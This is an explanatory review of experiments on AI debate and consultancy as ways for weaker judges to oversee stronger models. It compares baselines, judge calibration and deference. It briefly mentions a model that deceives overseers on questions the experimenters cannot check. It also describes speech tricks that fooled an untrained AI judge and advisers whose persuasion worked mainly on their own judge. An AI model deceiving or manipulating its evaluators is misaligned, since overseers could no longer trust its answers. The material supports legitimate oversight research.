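The left side is how many times as likely the judge is to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, and the right side is the adviser's odds of being right. The same condition applies to open debate, with the protagonist in place of the adviser.

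Suppose the judge in the invented example sides with the protagonist 90% of the time when the protagonist is right and 60% when the protagonist is wrong. It rejects wrong answers four times as readily as correct ones (40% against 10%). If those rates applied to all three kinds of task, the measured accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices would give these results:

| Task type | Adviser's choices correct (measured) | Ratio needed to beat adopting the answer | Debate score (invented judge) | Gain over adopting the answer |
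|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 88% | 7.3 | 84.0% | −4.0 points |
| Text, nothing hidden | 84% | 5.3 | 82.0% | −2.0 points |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 | 75.5% | +4.5 points |

The judge is equally discerning in every row, and only the adviser's accuracy changes. The judge does better than the baseline of adopting the adviser's answer whenever the adviser is right less than 80% of the time. If the adviser were right 60% of the time, the judge's lead would be 10 points. The baseline becomes harder to beat as the adviser gets more accurate, even if debate works as well as before.

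One commentator argued online that a weak judge could only do worse by not trusting Gemini 1.5 Pro, since that model was known not to be deceptive. One of the researchers replied that a judge should in theory be able to do better than that, because even an honest model makes mistakes. The formula supports the researcher's point, but the ratios in the table show how discerning the judge would have to be.

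The commentator also said that the experiment mainly shows how hard it is to beat simply trusting the stronger model, and that this trust fails when oversight matters most. The researcher thought this went too far, given the mixed results and the lack of training. But the point about trust is a good reason to be careful with this baseline. Its score depends on *p*, and experimenters can measure *p* only on questions whose answers they know. A model that deceives its overseers on other questions could have a much lower *p* there, and the baseline would not reveal it.

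### When the adviser has chosen wrongly

Overall accuracy does not show the result that Kenton and colleagues consider most important for training. Judges accepted an open adviser's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when the adviser was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong.

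Wrong choices make up only 12% of the hidden-source questions and 16% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so doing better on them adds little to the average. They matter more when a judge's verdict serves as the reward in training. The table continues the invented example for an adviser who is right 84% of the time:

| Protocol | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Accuracy | Difference in acceptance |
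|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the answer | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 0 points |
| Open consultancy | 98% | 98% | 82.6% | 0 points |
| Open debate | 90% | 60% | 82.0% | 30 points |

Open debate has the lowest accuracy of the three and is the only one that rewards correct choices more than wrong ones. Under the other two, a model would receive the same reward for wrong answers as for correct ones, so training could strengthen both. Kenton and colleagues warn that open consultancy risks amplifying a model's errors in this way. They used the judge's verdict as the score, whereas Roger would have used the adviser's choice, because they were interested in the feedback an adviser would receive during training.

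The correct and wrong choices in these results come from different questions, and the questions answered wrongly are probably harder. A model would learn to change a wrong answer from the difference in reward between the two answers to the same question. If the judge finds the correct answer more convincing on the questions the adviser gets wrong, training could still correct the adviser, even when the average acceptance rates are equal.

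The existing transcripts could help settle this. For every question the adviser got wrong, the discarded session contains the same model arguing for the correct answer to the same judge, so comparing the two sessions would show which choice earned more. Open debate has a similar problem, since its protagonists also chose wrongly on the harder questions, but its judge always hears a case for the other answer.

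Roger thought these data came closer to measuring the effects of training than his own proposed score would have, but still did not measure them. He suggested an intermediate test that needs little compute, in which a model writes eight arguments for each answer and submits the one that the judge finds most convincing. That would show which answer a persuasive adviser would settle on. He called the test somewhat unrealistic because it assumes the adviser can predict the judge perfectly. The DeepMind group later trained models with debate in its 2026 study.

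### Judges with more practice at answering than at judging

Kenton and colleagues offer an explanation for debate's poor results against direct answering. Developers choose training methods partly by benchmark scores, and benchmarks usually consist of direct questions, which are also what users mostly ask. The judge models have therefore had a lot of practice at answering directly and probably very little at weighing two opposing arguments. On this view, the results of the comparison depend on the judge's training as well as on the value of debate.

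Some other results from Kenton and colleagues fit this explanation. Judges favored one answer position more strongly in debates than under the other protocols, a basic judging error that lowers accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gave the wrong verdict. Twelve of these debates were on logic puzzles, and in 11 of them the judge made a logical mistake. Often the debater with the correct answer had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it.

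The 12 debates on TruthfulQA were less clear-cut. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer found a reading that supported it. Two errors came from poor debating by the honest side, two from an inattentive judge and one from faulty logic. The last debate couldn't be judged without outside information. Practice at judging might have prevented some of these errors, but it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the questions.

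The explanation remains a hypothesis, because this study didn't train any judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges on debates and running the comparison with people. If training raised the debate score, researchers would still have to decide how much training to allow the baseline. A judge trained on debates about mathematics problems would also see many such problems and their answers, and might get better at answering them without a debate. A fair comparison would test the trained judge both with and without debates.

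This study's direct-answering baseline was also easier to beat than Khan and colleagues' baseline, which was the best of four prompting methods. The judge normally got one prompt with no worked examples and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Debate still did little or no better than this baseline.

The study includes no baseline that uses as much computation as debate. With four drafts for every argument, each debate needs 24 drafts, six selections and a verdict, or 31 model calls, compared with one for direct answering. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that debate among models was no better at reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of answers. One of the DeepMind researchers argued that the extra computation matters less if debate is only a training method, because the trained model can then answer users without a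 debate.

### A replication on mathematics problems

A smaller experiment by other researchers produced a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics. For each of 100 problems, a model wrote a wrong answer and a false proof, so the judge had two answers to choose from. Four models judged, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and seven models argued. Nothing was hidden from the judge. Each debate lasted one round, so the debaters never replied to each other.

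Debate was only slightly better than forced consultancy and did not consistently beat the unassisted judge. With 100 questions, a score of 80% could be off by about 8 points either way, so the experiment could not reliably measure a small gain. It does show that the weak result against direct answering isn't limited to Google's models or the DeepMind group's instructions.

Both groups also asked whether debate helps more when the debaters are more persuasive. If it did, a gain that is small today might grow as models improve. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they won and found that, on hidden-source tasks, judges were more accurate with the stronger debaters. On tasks where nothing was hidden, the debaters differed less in strength and the judge's accuracy changed little. The replication found no positive relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy.

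That second result is weak evidence about more capable debaters, because persuasiveness didn't rise with capability in the replication. All four judges rated GPT-3.5 Turbo a more persuasive debater than GPT-4o, and both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven. Judges also seemed to favor models related to themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. This bias can affect which debater wins, an effect that is absent when a judge answers alone.

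## Two consultants instead of one

Debate may beat a single adviser for several reasons. The judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two cases directly, and can read each side's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by adding two baselines that lie between forced consultancy and debate. Hearing both sides accounted for most of debate's advantage, and the replies added almost nothing.

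The questions were about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters and advisers were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a much more capable model whose only disadvantage was not having the story. Each debater or adviser made two speeches.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their models to persuade, whereas Khan and colleagues mainly selected the best of several drafts. The models first learned to imitate speeches by students and GPT-4-Turbo from the two earlier story studies. They then practised against copies of themselves. At each turn a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each one. Training made the model more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending. The advisers trained in the same way but without an opponent. The reward did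 not depend on which answer was correct.

### A judge trained to doubt its advisers

Because Khan and colleagues' AI judge had agreed with almost any adviser, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge too, using 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the earlier studies. It learned to predict the human judges' verdicts and how confident they had been. About 10% of those verdicts were probably wrong, but they included the judges' level of confidence, which a list of correct answers would not. In an early trial, training on the human verdicts gave better calibration than training on the correct answers.

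A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it rates as 70% likely, about 70% should be correct. In forced consultancy the adviser is right half the time, so a calibrated judge's ratings of the advisers' answers have to average 50%. A judge who is highly confident in nine advisers out of ten can't be calibrated. (A calibrated judge can still side with most advisers. It could rate nine tenths of them at 55% and the rest at 5%, for example.)

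In the early trial, the untrained judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had a Brier score of 0.29. This score is the average squared error of the judge's probabilities, so lower is better, and a judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Training lowered the score to 0.17 and raised the judge's accuracy in debates from 69% to 74%. The judge also stopped favoring the adviser's answer in consultancy. Before training, repeating the question together with the debater's own answer raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points, as did ending a speech with a line that looked like a verdict. Neither trick worked after training.

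The judge's instructions in the main experiment also encouraged doubt. They explained that half of the advisers had to defend a wrong answer, and told the judge to trust only verified quotes and to consider whether the adviser would have had better arguments if its answer were correct.

At first, the judge sided with the adviser too rarely, in only 36% of sessions before the advisers were trained to persuade and about 50% afterwards. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the small model's speeches seemed weak or unfamiliar to a judge trained on human and GPT-4-Turbo advisers. A judge calibrated with one set of advisers may not be calibrated with another, though this judge's error made it harder to fool.

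### From one side to both

Forced consultancy, which Arnesen and colleagues call single consultancy, shows the judge only one side. Ensembled consultancy runs two of these sessions for each question, one for each answer, and averages the verdicts. The judge scores each session without seeing the other. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of *a* after hearing A's adviser, and gives answer B a probability of *b* after hearing B's adviser. The second verdict implies a probability of 1 − *b* for A, so the average for A is

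(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2.

This is above 50% whenever *a* is greater than *b*. The ensembled verdict therefore goes to the answer whose adviser is more convincing, regardless of how easily advisers convince the judge in general.

The following invented example has a judge who scores every adviser 25 points too high:

| Question | Score for the correct adviser | Score for the wrong adviser | Correct verdicts in forced consultancy | Ensembled probability of the correct answer |
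|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 2 of 2 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 1 of 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 1 of 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 85% | 1 of 2 | 42.5% |

Forced consultancy gets 5 of 8 verdicts right (62.5%), while ensembled consultancy gets 3 of 4 questions right (75%). If the judge lowered every score by 25 points, forced consultancy would also reach 75%, and the ensembled results would not change. Averaging removes the effect of the judge's general credulity, but it can't correct the error on question 4, where the wrong answer has the stronger case.

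The two baselines can differ only on questions where the judge accepts both advisers or rejects both. Even a calibrated judge will face some of these, because sometimes both answers are easy to defend and sometimes neither is. The gap between forced and ensembled consultancy therefore includes both calibration error and the benefit of knowing how strong the other side's case is.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both advisers' speeches in one transcript before giving a single verdict. The advisers still write without seeing each other's speeches, and they have trained without opponents. Comparing this baseline with ensembled consultancy shows what the judge gains from weighing the arguments side by side.

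Unlike the consultants in double consultancy, debaters can answer each other and have practised against an opponent. The comparison measures both effects together, so if debate does better, refutation is not necessarily the reason.

### What each step added

Arnesen and colleagues used 433 questions to test versions of their models saved at different stages of training. They also asked the debate model, before its practice debates, which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct answer on 66% of the questions, and they treated those questions as the easier ones.

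| Protocol | Average accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions | Change with training | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% | No clear change | +9 points |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% | No clear change | +5 points |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% | No clear change | +2 points |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% | +4 points | – |

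Combining the scores for easier and harder questions gives a slightly more exact breakdown of debate's 9-point gain over forced consultancy. Scoring both sides separately accounts for about 4.6 points, reading them together for another 2.9, and debating for the last 1.5, so only about a sixth of the gain remains when the baseline is double consultancy.

With 433 questions, a score near 77% for one version of the model could be off by about 4 points either way. Comparisons between protocols are more precise than that, because all the protocols used the same questions and the averages cover several versions. A difference of 1.5 points is still small enough to treat with caution.

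Nearly all of that difference comes from the harder questions, where debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helps most when the model's own choice is wrong, but there were only about 147 harder questions.

Debate became 4 points more accurate between the start and end of practice, while none of the three consultancy baselines showed a reliable trend. If debate improved steadily, we can estimate from the averages that its accuracy rose from about 75% to 79%. Its lead over double consultancy would then have grown from nothing to about 3.5 points, and its lead over forced consultancy from 7 to 11. By the end, the lead over double consultancy would be about a third of the lead over forced consultancy.

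In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael presented this trend as the main result because debate was the only protocol in which more persuasive models led to significantly more accurate judging. The p-value is below one in a million. With only one verdict per question before and after practice, a 4-point rise on 433 questions couldn't produce a p-value that low, so the test must use more data, presumably from the versions in between. Repeated verdicts reduce noise in the judging but don't show how well the result would hold for other stories.

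Another baseline is to always adopt the answer the model preferred to defend, which would score 66%. Debate scored 11 points higher than this, and forced consultancy 2 points higher. Deferring to the model was easier to beat here than in Kenton and colleagues' experiments because the model was small and had been trained to argue for assigned answers but not to choose between them.

The ensembled score is also relevant to the dispute over open consultancy. Ensembled consultancy and Roger's version both get a question right when the correct answer is the more convincing one, which was the case for about 72% of the questions with these advisers and this judge. An adviser that predicted the judge perfectly and always defended the answer it could argue more convincingly would therefore have scored about 72%, compared with 77% for debate. The ensembled score also didn't rise as the advisers became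 more persuasive. A stronger adviser might do better, as might one that couldn't predict the judge's mistakes.

### Replies and practice

Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models to debate for only one turn. Neither side can answer the other in such a debate, so the judge sees the same format as in one-turn double consultancy. The only intended difference is that the debaters were trained for a judge who would also read an opponent, while the consultants were trained for a judge who would read them alone.

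Cutting debates from two turns to one, which removed the replies, did not measurably reduce the judge's accuracy. Debate still had an advantage over double consultancy. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training, but from the middle of training onwards, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants. The difference was statistically significant for every version of the consultants except the last.

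Refutation therefore explains little or none of debate's remaining gain, and practice against an opponent is a better explanation. An earlier trial by the same group is consistent with this. It used one-turn arguments by 16 versions of other open models, only four of which had practised through preference training. Debate and double consultancy were about equally accurate (p = 0.38), and both improved by nearly the same amount as the models became more skilled. However, debate was more accurate than ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01).

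The models learned different habits from the two kinds of practice. By the end, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The advisers used 70% fewer quotes, although this drop was barely significant because the amount varied so much. In an adviser's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first, despite instructions to look for new material. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent discourages this, because an unsupported speech looks worse next to one with good evidence.

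The advisers became more convincing with practice, but this didn't help the judge. If forced consultancy scored 68% both before and after practice, the acceptance rates of 36% and 50% imply that the judge's acceptance of correct advice rose from 54% to 68%, and its acceptance of wrong advice from 18% to 32%. Both rose by 14 percentage points, so the extra mistakes cancelled out the extra correct verdicts.

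Some of what the advisers learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge they trained with. Arnesen and colleagues also had the speeches judged by GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the advisers. A baseline with trained advisers therefore depends partly on which judge they trained with, even when that judge is well calibrated.

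The weak effect of replies may be due more to these debaters than to refutation itself. Arnesen and colleagues found passages in the transcripts that looked like rebuttals, but little sign that they changed the verdicts. Either the small model wrote poor rebuttals or the judge didn't use good ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Stronger models don't necessarily change the result, since *When does debate help a weak judge* also found no benefit from rebuttals on code, logic and mathematics. But replies may add little when the judge has to find quotes in a hidden story, because two good opening speeches can already contain the decisive passages. They might be more useful for a long chain of reasoning, where someone may need to point out the step that fails.

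## Judges' own earlier answers as the baseline

Experimenters can also compare each judge's answers to a question before and after a debate or a consultancy. The judge's first answer, given alone, serves as an unassisted baseline from the same person on the same question.

On a hidden-source task, these first answers are little better than guesses. On matters of public knowledge, people arrive with opinions, and those opinions can be right or wrong before any debate begins. The design then separates two kinds of change:

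accuracy after = accuracy before + wrong answers corrected − right answers lost.

If a second group of judges goes through forced consultancy in the same way, there are three ways to measure debate's gain: the rise from the debate judges' own starting score, the difference between the two groups' final scores, and the debate group's rise minus the consultancy group's rise. These are all equal only if both groups start with the same score and consultancy doesn't change its group's score.

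### Two groups of judges on COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 121 claims about COVID-19, which judges labeled true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser. It could cite web pages, including misinformation the researchers had collected to support the wrong side. The judges saw only the arguments. Sessions lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions under both protocols.

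The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Forced consultancy | Gain over own start | Gain over consultancy's final score | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | +6.9 | +10.1 | +8.3 |
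| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | +6.9 | +15.2 | +14.4 |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | +7.0 | +4.7 | +2.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate benefited mainstream judges most, with a 15.2-point advantage over consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for skeptics. But both groups gained 7 points from debate when measured from their own starting scores. The advantages differ because consultancy affected the two groups differently.

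Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges. Debate raised their scores by 6.9 points, consultancy lowered them by 7.5, and the debate sessions started 0.8 points higher, so about half of the advantage came from consultancy making judges worse. Among skeptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and 2.7 of those points were present before the judges read any arguments.

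Mainstream judges corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions under either protocol, but they gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The session counts show that consultancy hurt mainstream judges more than skeptics because they accepted wrong advice more often (71% of the time, against 53% for skeptics). The two groups accepted correct advice at similar rates, 86% for mainstream judges and 82% for skeptics.

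Judges' confidence changed in a similar way. Across all judges, the Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. The worsening with consultancy accounts for about two-thirds of the final difference between the two protocols.

The study's design probably favors debate under all three calculations. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The starting scores differ by less than 2 points, so the chosen judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But starting scores don't measure how carefully judges read arguments, and the chosen judges had also had practice.

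### Why a good judge loses by listening

Some of the loss under forced consultancy is a matter of arithmetic. Let *s* be the judge's accuracy before the session and *p* the adviser's accuracy. Suppose the judge simply adopts the adviser's answer in a fraction *f* of sessions, whatever the arguments, and otherwise keeps the first answer. The judge's accuracy then changes by

*f* × (*p* − *s*).

In forced consultancy *p* is ½, so deferring hurts judges who start above 50% accuracy and helps those who start below it. A mainstream judge who started at 63.4% would lose 13.4 points by always deferring, but the actual loss was 7.5 points.

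The before-and-after design shows that the judges started out better than their adviser, which a comparison of final scores alone would miss. With this design, the same amount of deference can look like harm in one group and like learning in another, depending only on each group's starting score.

### Three gains from one experiment

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote a true and a false statement for each of 100 subtopics, without having experts check them. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research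 and gave up.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of at most 100 words. Debate judges read a finished transcript, while consultancy judges could question their adviser. The five human experiments included 507 people. Of these, 92 judged single debates on the statement they had first answered, and 80 went through forced consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy lowered it from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could easily explain.

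| What debate is compared with | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' own start | 57.6 − 41.3 | +16.3 points |
| Consultancy's final score | 57.6 − 48.75 | +8.9 points |
| Consultancy's change (difference in changes) | 16.3 − (−2.5) | +18.8 points |

The largest gain is more than twice the smallest because the debate group started 10 points lower. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) describes the same problem in clinical trials. When the treated group happens to start low, comparing final scores understates the treatment's effect, while comparing changes overstates it because an unusually low group tends to move back towards the average even without treatment.

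Their remedy is to adjust the final scores for the starting scores. The method is meant for continuous measures such as blood pressure, but for answers that are either right or wrong, counting the people who switched allows a similar adjustment. In the debate group, 4 of the 38 people who started right switched to a wrong answer, and 19 of the 54 who started wrong switched to the right one. In the consultancy group, the corresponding figures were 18 of 41 and 16 of 39.

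If both groups had started at 46%, the average over all 172 people, and had switched at these same rates, debate would have ended at about 60% and consultancy at about 48%, a gain of 12 points for debate. That is probably the fairest single figure, but with groups this small, chance could move any of these gains by about 15 points either way.

Judges also switched answers in the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 20% of sessions under both protocols, but from right to wrong in 4% of debates and 22.5% of consultancies. In both experiments, debate did better than a lone adviser because fewer judges abandoned correct answers. Neither study had a group that answered twice with nothing in between, so nobody knows how many judges would have switched on their own.

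Carro and colleagues first asked every judge a general question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and most of the imbalance came from judges who got it wrong. Among those who got it right, the debate and consultancy groups started almost level, at 61.7% and 60.4%, and debate's advantage was similar by final scores (11.9 points) and by difference in changes (10.6 points). Among those who got it wrong, the debate group started at only 20% and the consultancy group at 37.5%, so debate's advantage was 10.1 points by final scores but 27.6 by difference in changes.

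### Starting below chance

The debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so its members would have improved by 8.7 points if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. More than half of the 16.3-point gain over their own start is no larger than that. (A low start is not surprising here, since the false statements fit a mistaken general belief that about half of the judges held.)

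The final score of 57.6% is also less impressive compared with chance (50%) than with the 41.3% baseline. Of the 92 answers, 53 were right, and if everyone had guessed, a score at least that far from 50% in either direction would occur about 18% of the time.

Two other groups in the same study provide better evidence. Their members answered alone and then again after reading a debate, before discussing their verdicts with each other or with AI models. Between the first and second answers, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people who later joined human discussions, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who later joined mixed ones. Neither rise was statistically significant by itself.

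Across all 324 debate judges, the score rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Guessing can't explain the final score, and the starting score is close enough to 50% that the calculations give similar results. The gain is 10.2 points over the judges' own starting score, 9.9 over consultancy's final score, and 12.7 when the change under consultancy is subtracted from the change under debate. The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain because it still relies on only 80 consultancy judges.

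### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, which knew much more about the topics than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debates to 90.4% after (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.068). The two models started with about the same accuracy, so the difference must come from how they used the debates.

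| Judge | Before debate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 2 of 168 (1.2%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 17 of 162 (10.5%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 78.9% |
| People | 41.3% | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 57.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers at the same rate as the human judges, but it lost more of them because it started with more. If a judge that started at 85% accuracy switched answers at the human rates, debate would lower its accuracy by about 4 points. The rates might not carry over, since the few questions that such a judge gets wrong are probably hard ones. So the contrast in the paper's title, between people who benefit and weaker models that don't, partly reflects how many answers the judges had right before the debate. Carro and colleagues make the related suggestion that debate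 helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

Claude Sonnet 4 also went through forced consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Its final accuracy was 2.4 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but debate still lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points, 1.5 points less than consultancy did. An experiment that reported only the comparison with consultancy would have shown a small advantage for debate, even though this judge was more accurate before the debate. GPT-5.2 had no consultancy sessions, so its starting score is the only baseline.

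To get a lower starting score, the researchers also wrote a true or a false general belief into the judges' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy then started at about 52%, and neither protocol changed it much, but accuracy moved in opposite directions under the two beliefs. With consultancy, it fell from 92% to 75% under the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% under the false one. Both scores moved towards 50%, as they would for a judge who sometimes adopts the adviser's answer regardless of the arguments. With debate, both moved slightly away from 50%, as the judge's answers shifted towards the belief in its instructions.

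GPT-5.2 moved even more strongly toward its assigned belief after debates, from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. Its average rose by one percentage point. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of this movement may have come from following the instructions rather than responding to the arguments.

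### A usually reliable adviser

Both of these studies used an adviser who was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that such a baseline is likely to produce automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. Because the adviser is wrong so often, a judge who always defers to it will do badly. The even split lets experimenters measure the response to right and wrong advice equally well, but they can't use it to study what happens when judges know a model's real answer and know it is usually right, which is the situation that worries Recchia and colleagues.

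They therefore used an adviser of that kind. In their first study, on law, medicine and Lojban, 192 people each answered four questions. Participants gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and gave their probabilities again. The researchers had asked the model every question directly beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly. A random half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This resembles double consultancy, except that the reader could then question the model.

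| Baseline | Its score | Gain with both arguments (73%) | Gain with chat only (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own first answers | 55% | +18 points | +14 points |
| Chat only | 69% | +4 points | – |
| Adopting the model's direct answer | 75% | −2 points | −6 points |

Both arrangements look like clear successes when judges' final answers are compared with their own earlier ones. Neither improved on simply adopting the model's answer, and the people who only chatted did significantly worse than that. The 4-point advantage from showing both arguments was not significant.

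The deference formula explains why the first row is so easy to beat. The model's accuracy (*p*) is 75% and people's own accuracy (*s*) is 55%, so deferring more raises accuracy. The chat-only group rose to 69%, which is what would happen if people adopted the model's answer at random 70% of the time and otherwise kept their own, without judging anything the model told them. Under forced consultancy, the adviser is right only half the time, so the same deference lowers accuracy for anyone who starts above 50%. A one-sided adviser therefore builds the judge's deference into the baseline, and the adviser's accuracy determines whether that makes the baseline easier or harder to beat.

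Showing judges both arguments reduced their deference. A judge who started at even odds and moved by the average amount would have ended up 83% sure of the model's direct answer after only chatting, but 74% sure after also reading both arguments. Judges who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found the same with AI judges in open debate. The model's direct answer was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the benefit barely showed in overall accuracy.

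That benefit comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Also, in 20 of the 72 conversations where someone reached the correct answer although the model's direct answer was wrong, the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat and argued for it.

### What the first answer changes

Asking people to give an answer before they see any advice can itself affect how much they defer to it. In a medical imaging experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start with others who first had to record a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

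If debate experiments work the same way, the before-and-after design lowers *f* in the formula. Judges who start above 50% would then lose less accuracy in forced consultancy than if they hadn't been asked for a first answer, which would make forced consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. If the adviser were usually right, asking for a first answer would instead make judges less accurate, since they would miss out on good advice. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking only half of the judges in a debate experiment for a first answer.

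Judges' accuracy can also rise between the two answers for reasons other than the help being tested. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and about 20 minutes for online research. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. Accuracy rose from not far above 50% to 73% with the list and 74% without it.

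This large improvement may have come entirely from the web searches rather than the AI advice. Ten further people did the research without AI help and averaged 73%, though the group is too small for a precise comparison. A judge's earlier answer can't separate the adviser's contribution from the judge's own work, so the design needs a group that works for the same time without an adviser.

The research also made the other participants more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. They warn of an "implicit consultancy effect", in which evaluators lean towards a model's answer because they know it, or can guess it, before the oversight protocol begins. Such an evaluator's first answer is not an unassisted judgment. The starting score already includes part of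 the model's influence, so subtracting that score removes that part from the result.

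## Debate on code, logic and mathematics, 2026

In most earlier experiments, researchers prepared two answers to each question and the judge picked one. When a developer trains a model, however, the model writes a single solution and the judge decides whether it deserves a reward. Elasky and colleagues tested debate in that situation in 2026, using programming, logic and mathematics problems and hiding nothing from the judge. Debate often did better than a baseline in which the model argued for its own solution. Some of these gains shrank or disappeared when the baseline model submitted its solution without arguing for it.

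### One solution and a critic

In this version of debate, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, reasons about it, and then agrees or disagrees with it. After both give further speeches, a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The programming problems come from CodeContests+, which uses hidden tests to check whether a program works. The logic puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June the researchers added olympiad mathematics problems with a checkable final answer.

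Each judge came from the same family as the debaters. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the open-model families Qwen and gpt-oss, a smaller model judged a larger one. "Qwen3.5-122B/35B" means that the model with 122 billion parameters debated and the one with 35 billion judged.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with less capable models. Debate scored below the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and scored higher in one. Judges who saw only the solutions, with no speeches, did as well or better in nearly every condition. In one setup, two debaters each defended their own program. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy.

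The researchers later blamed that failure on the benchmark's faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. If a broken test rejected a sound program, the judge's approval of that program counted as a mistake. The researchers left this benchmark out of their main experiments in May.

### Two forms of open consultancy

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as the baseline. Open consultancy suits a task where the model produces its own answer, since forced consultancy would require deliberately wrong programs. In nearly all the comparisons, debate and consultancy started from the same solution.

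The researchers tested two forms of consultancy. In full consultancy, the proposer adds speeches in support of its solution. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees only the problem and the solution, much like an ordinary reward model. The difference between the two scores measures how the proposer's speeches affect the judge. Opening-only debate adds only the critic's first statement to the problem and solution.

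Two baselines from the earlier experiments fit this design poorly. One of them, direct answering, measures whether the judge can solve the problem, which is much harder than checking a solution. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles but labeled 76% of the solutions correctly without a critic.

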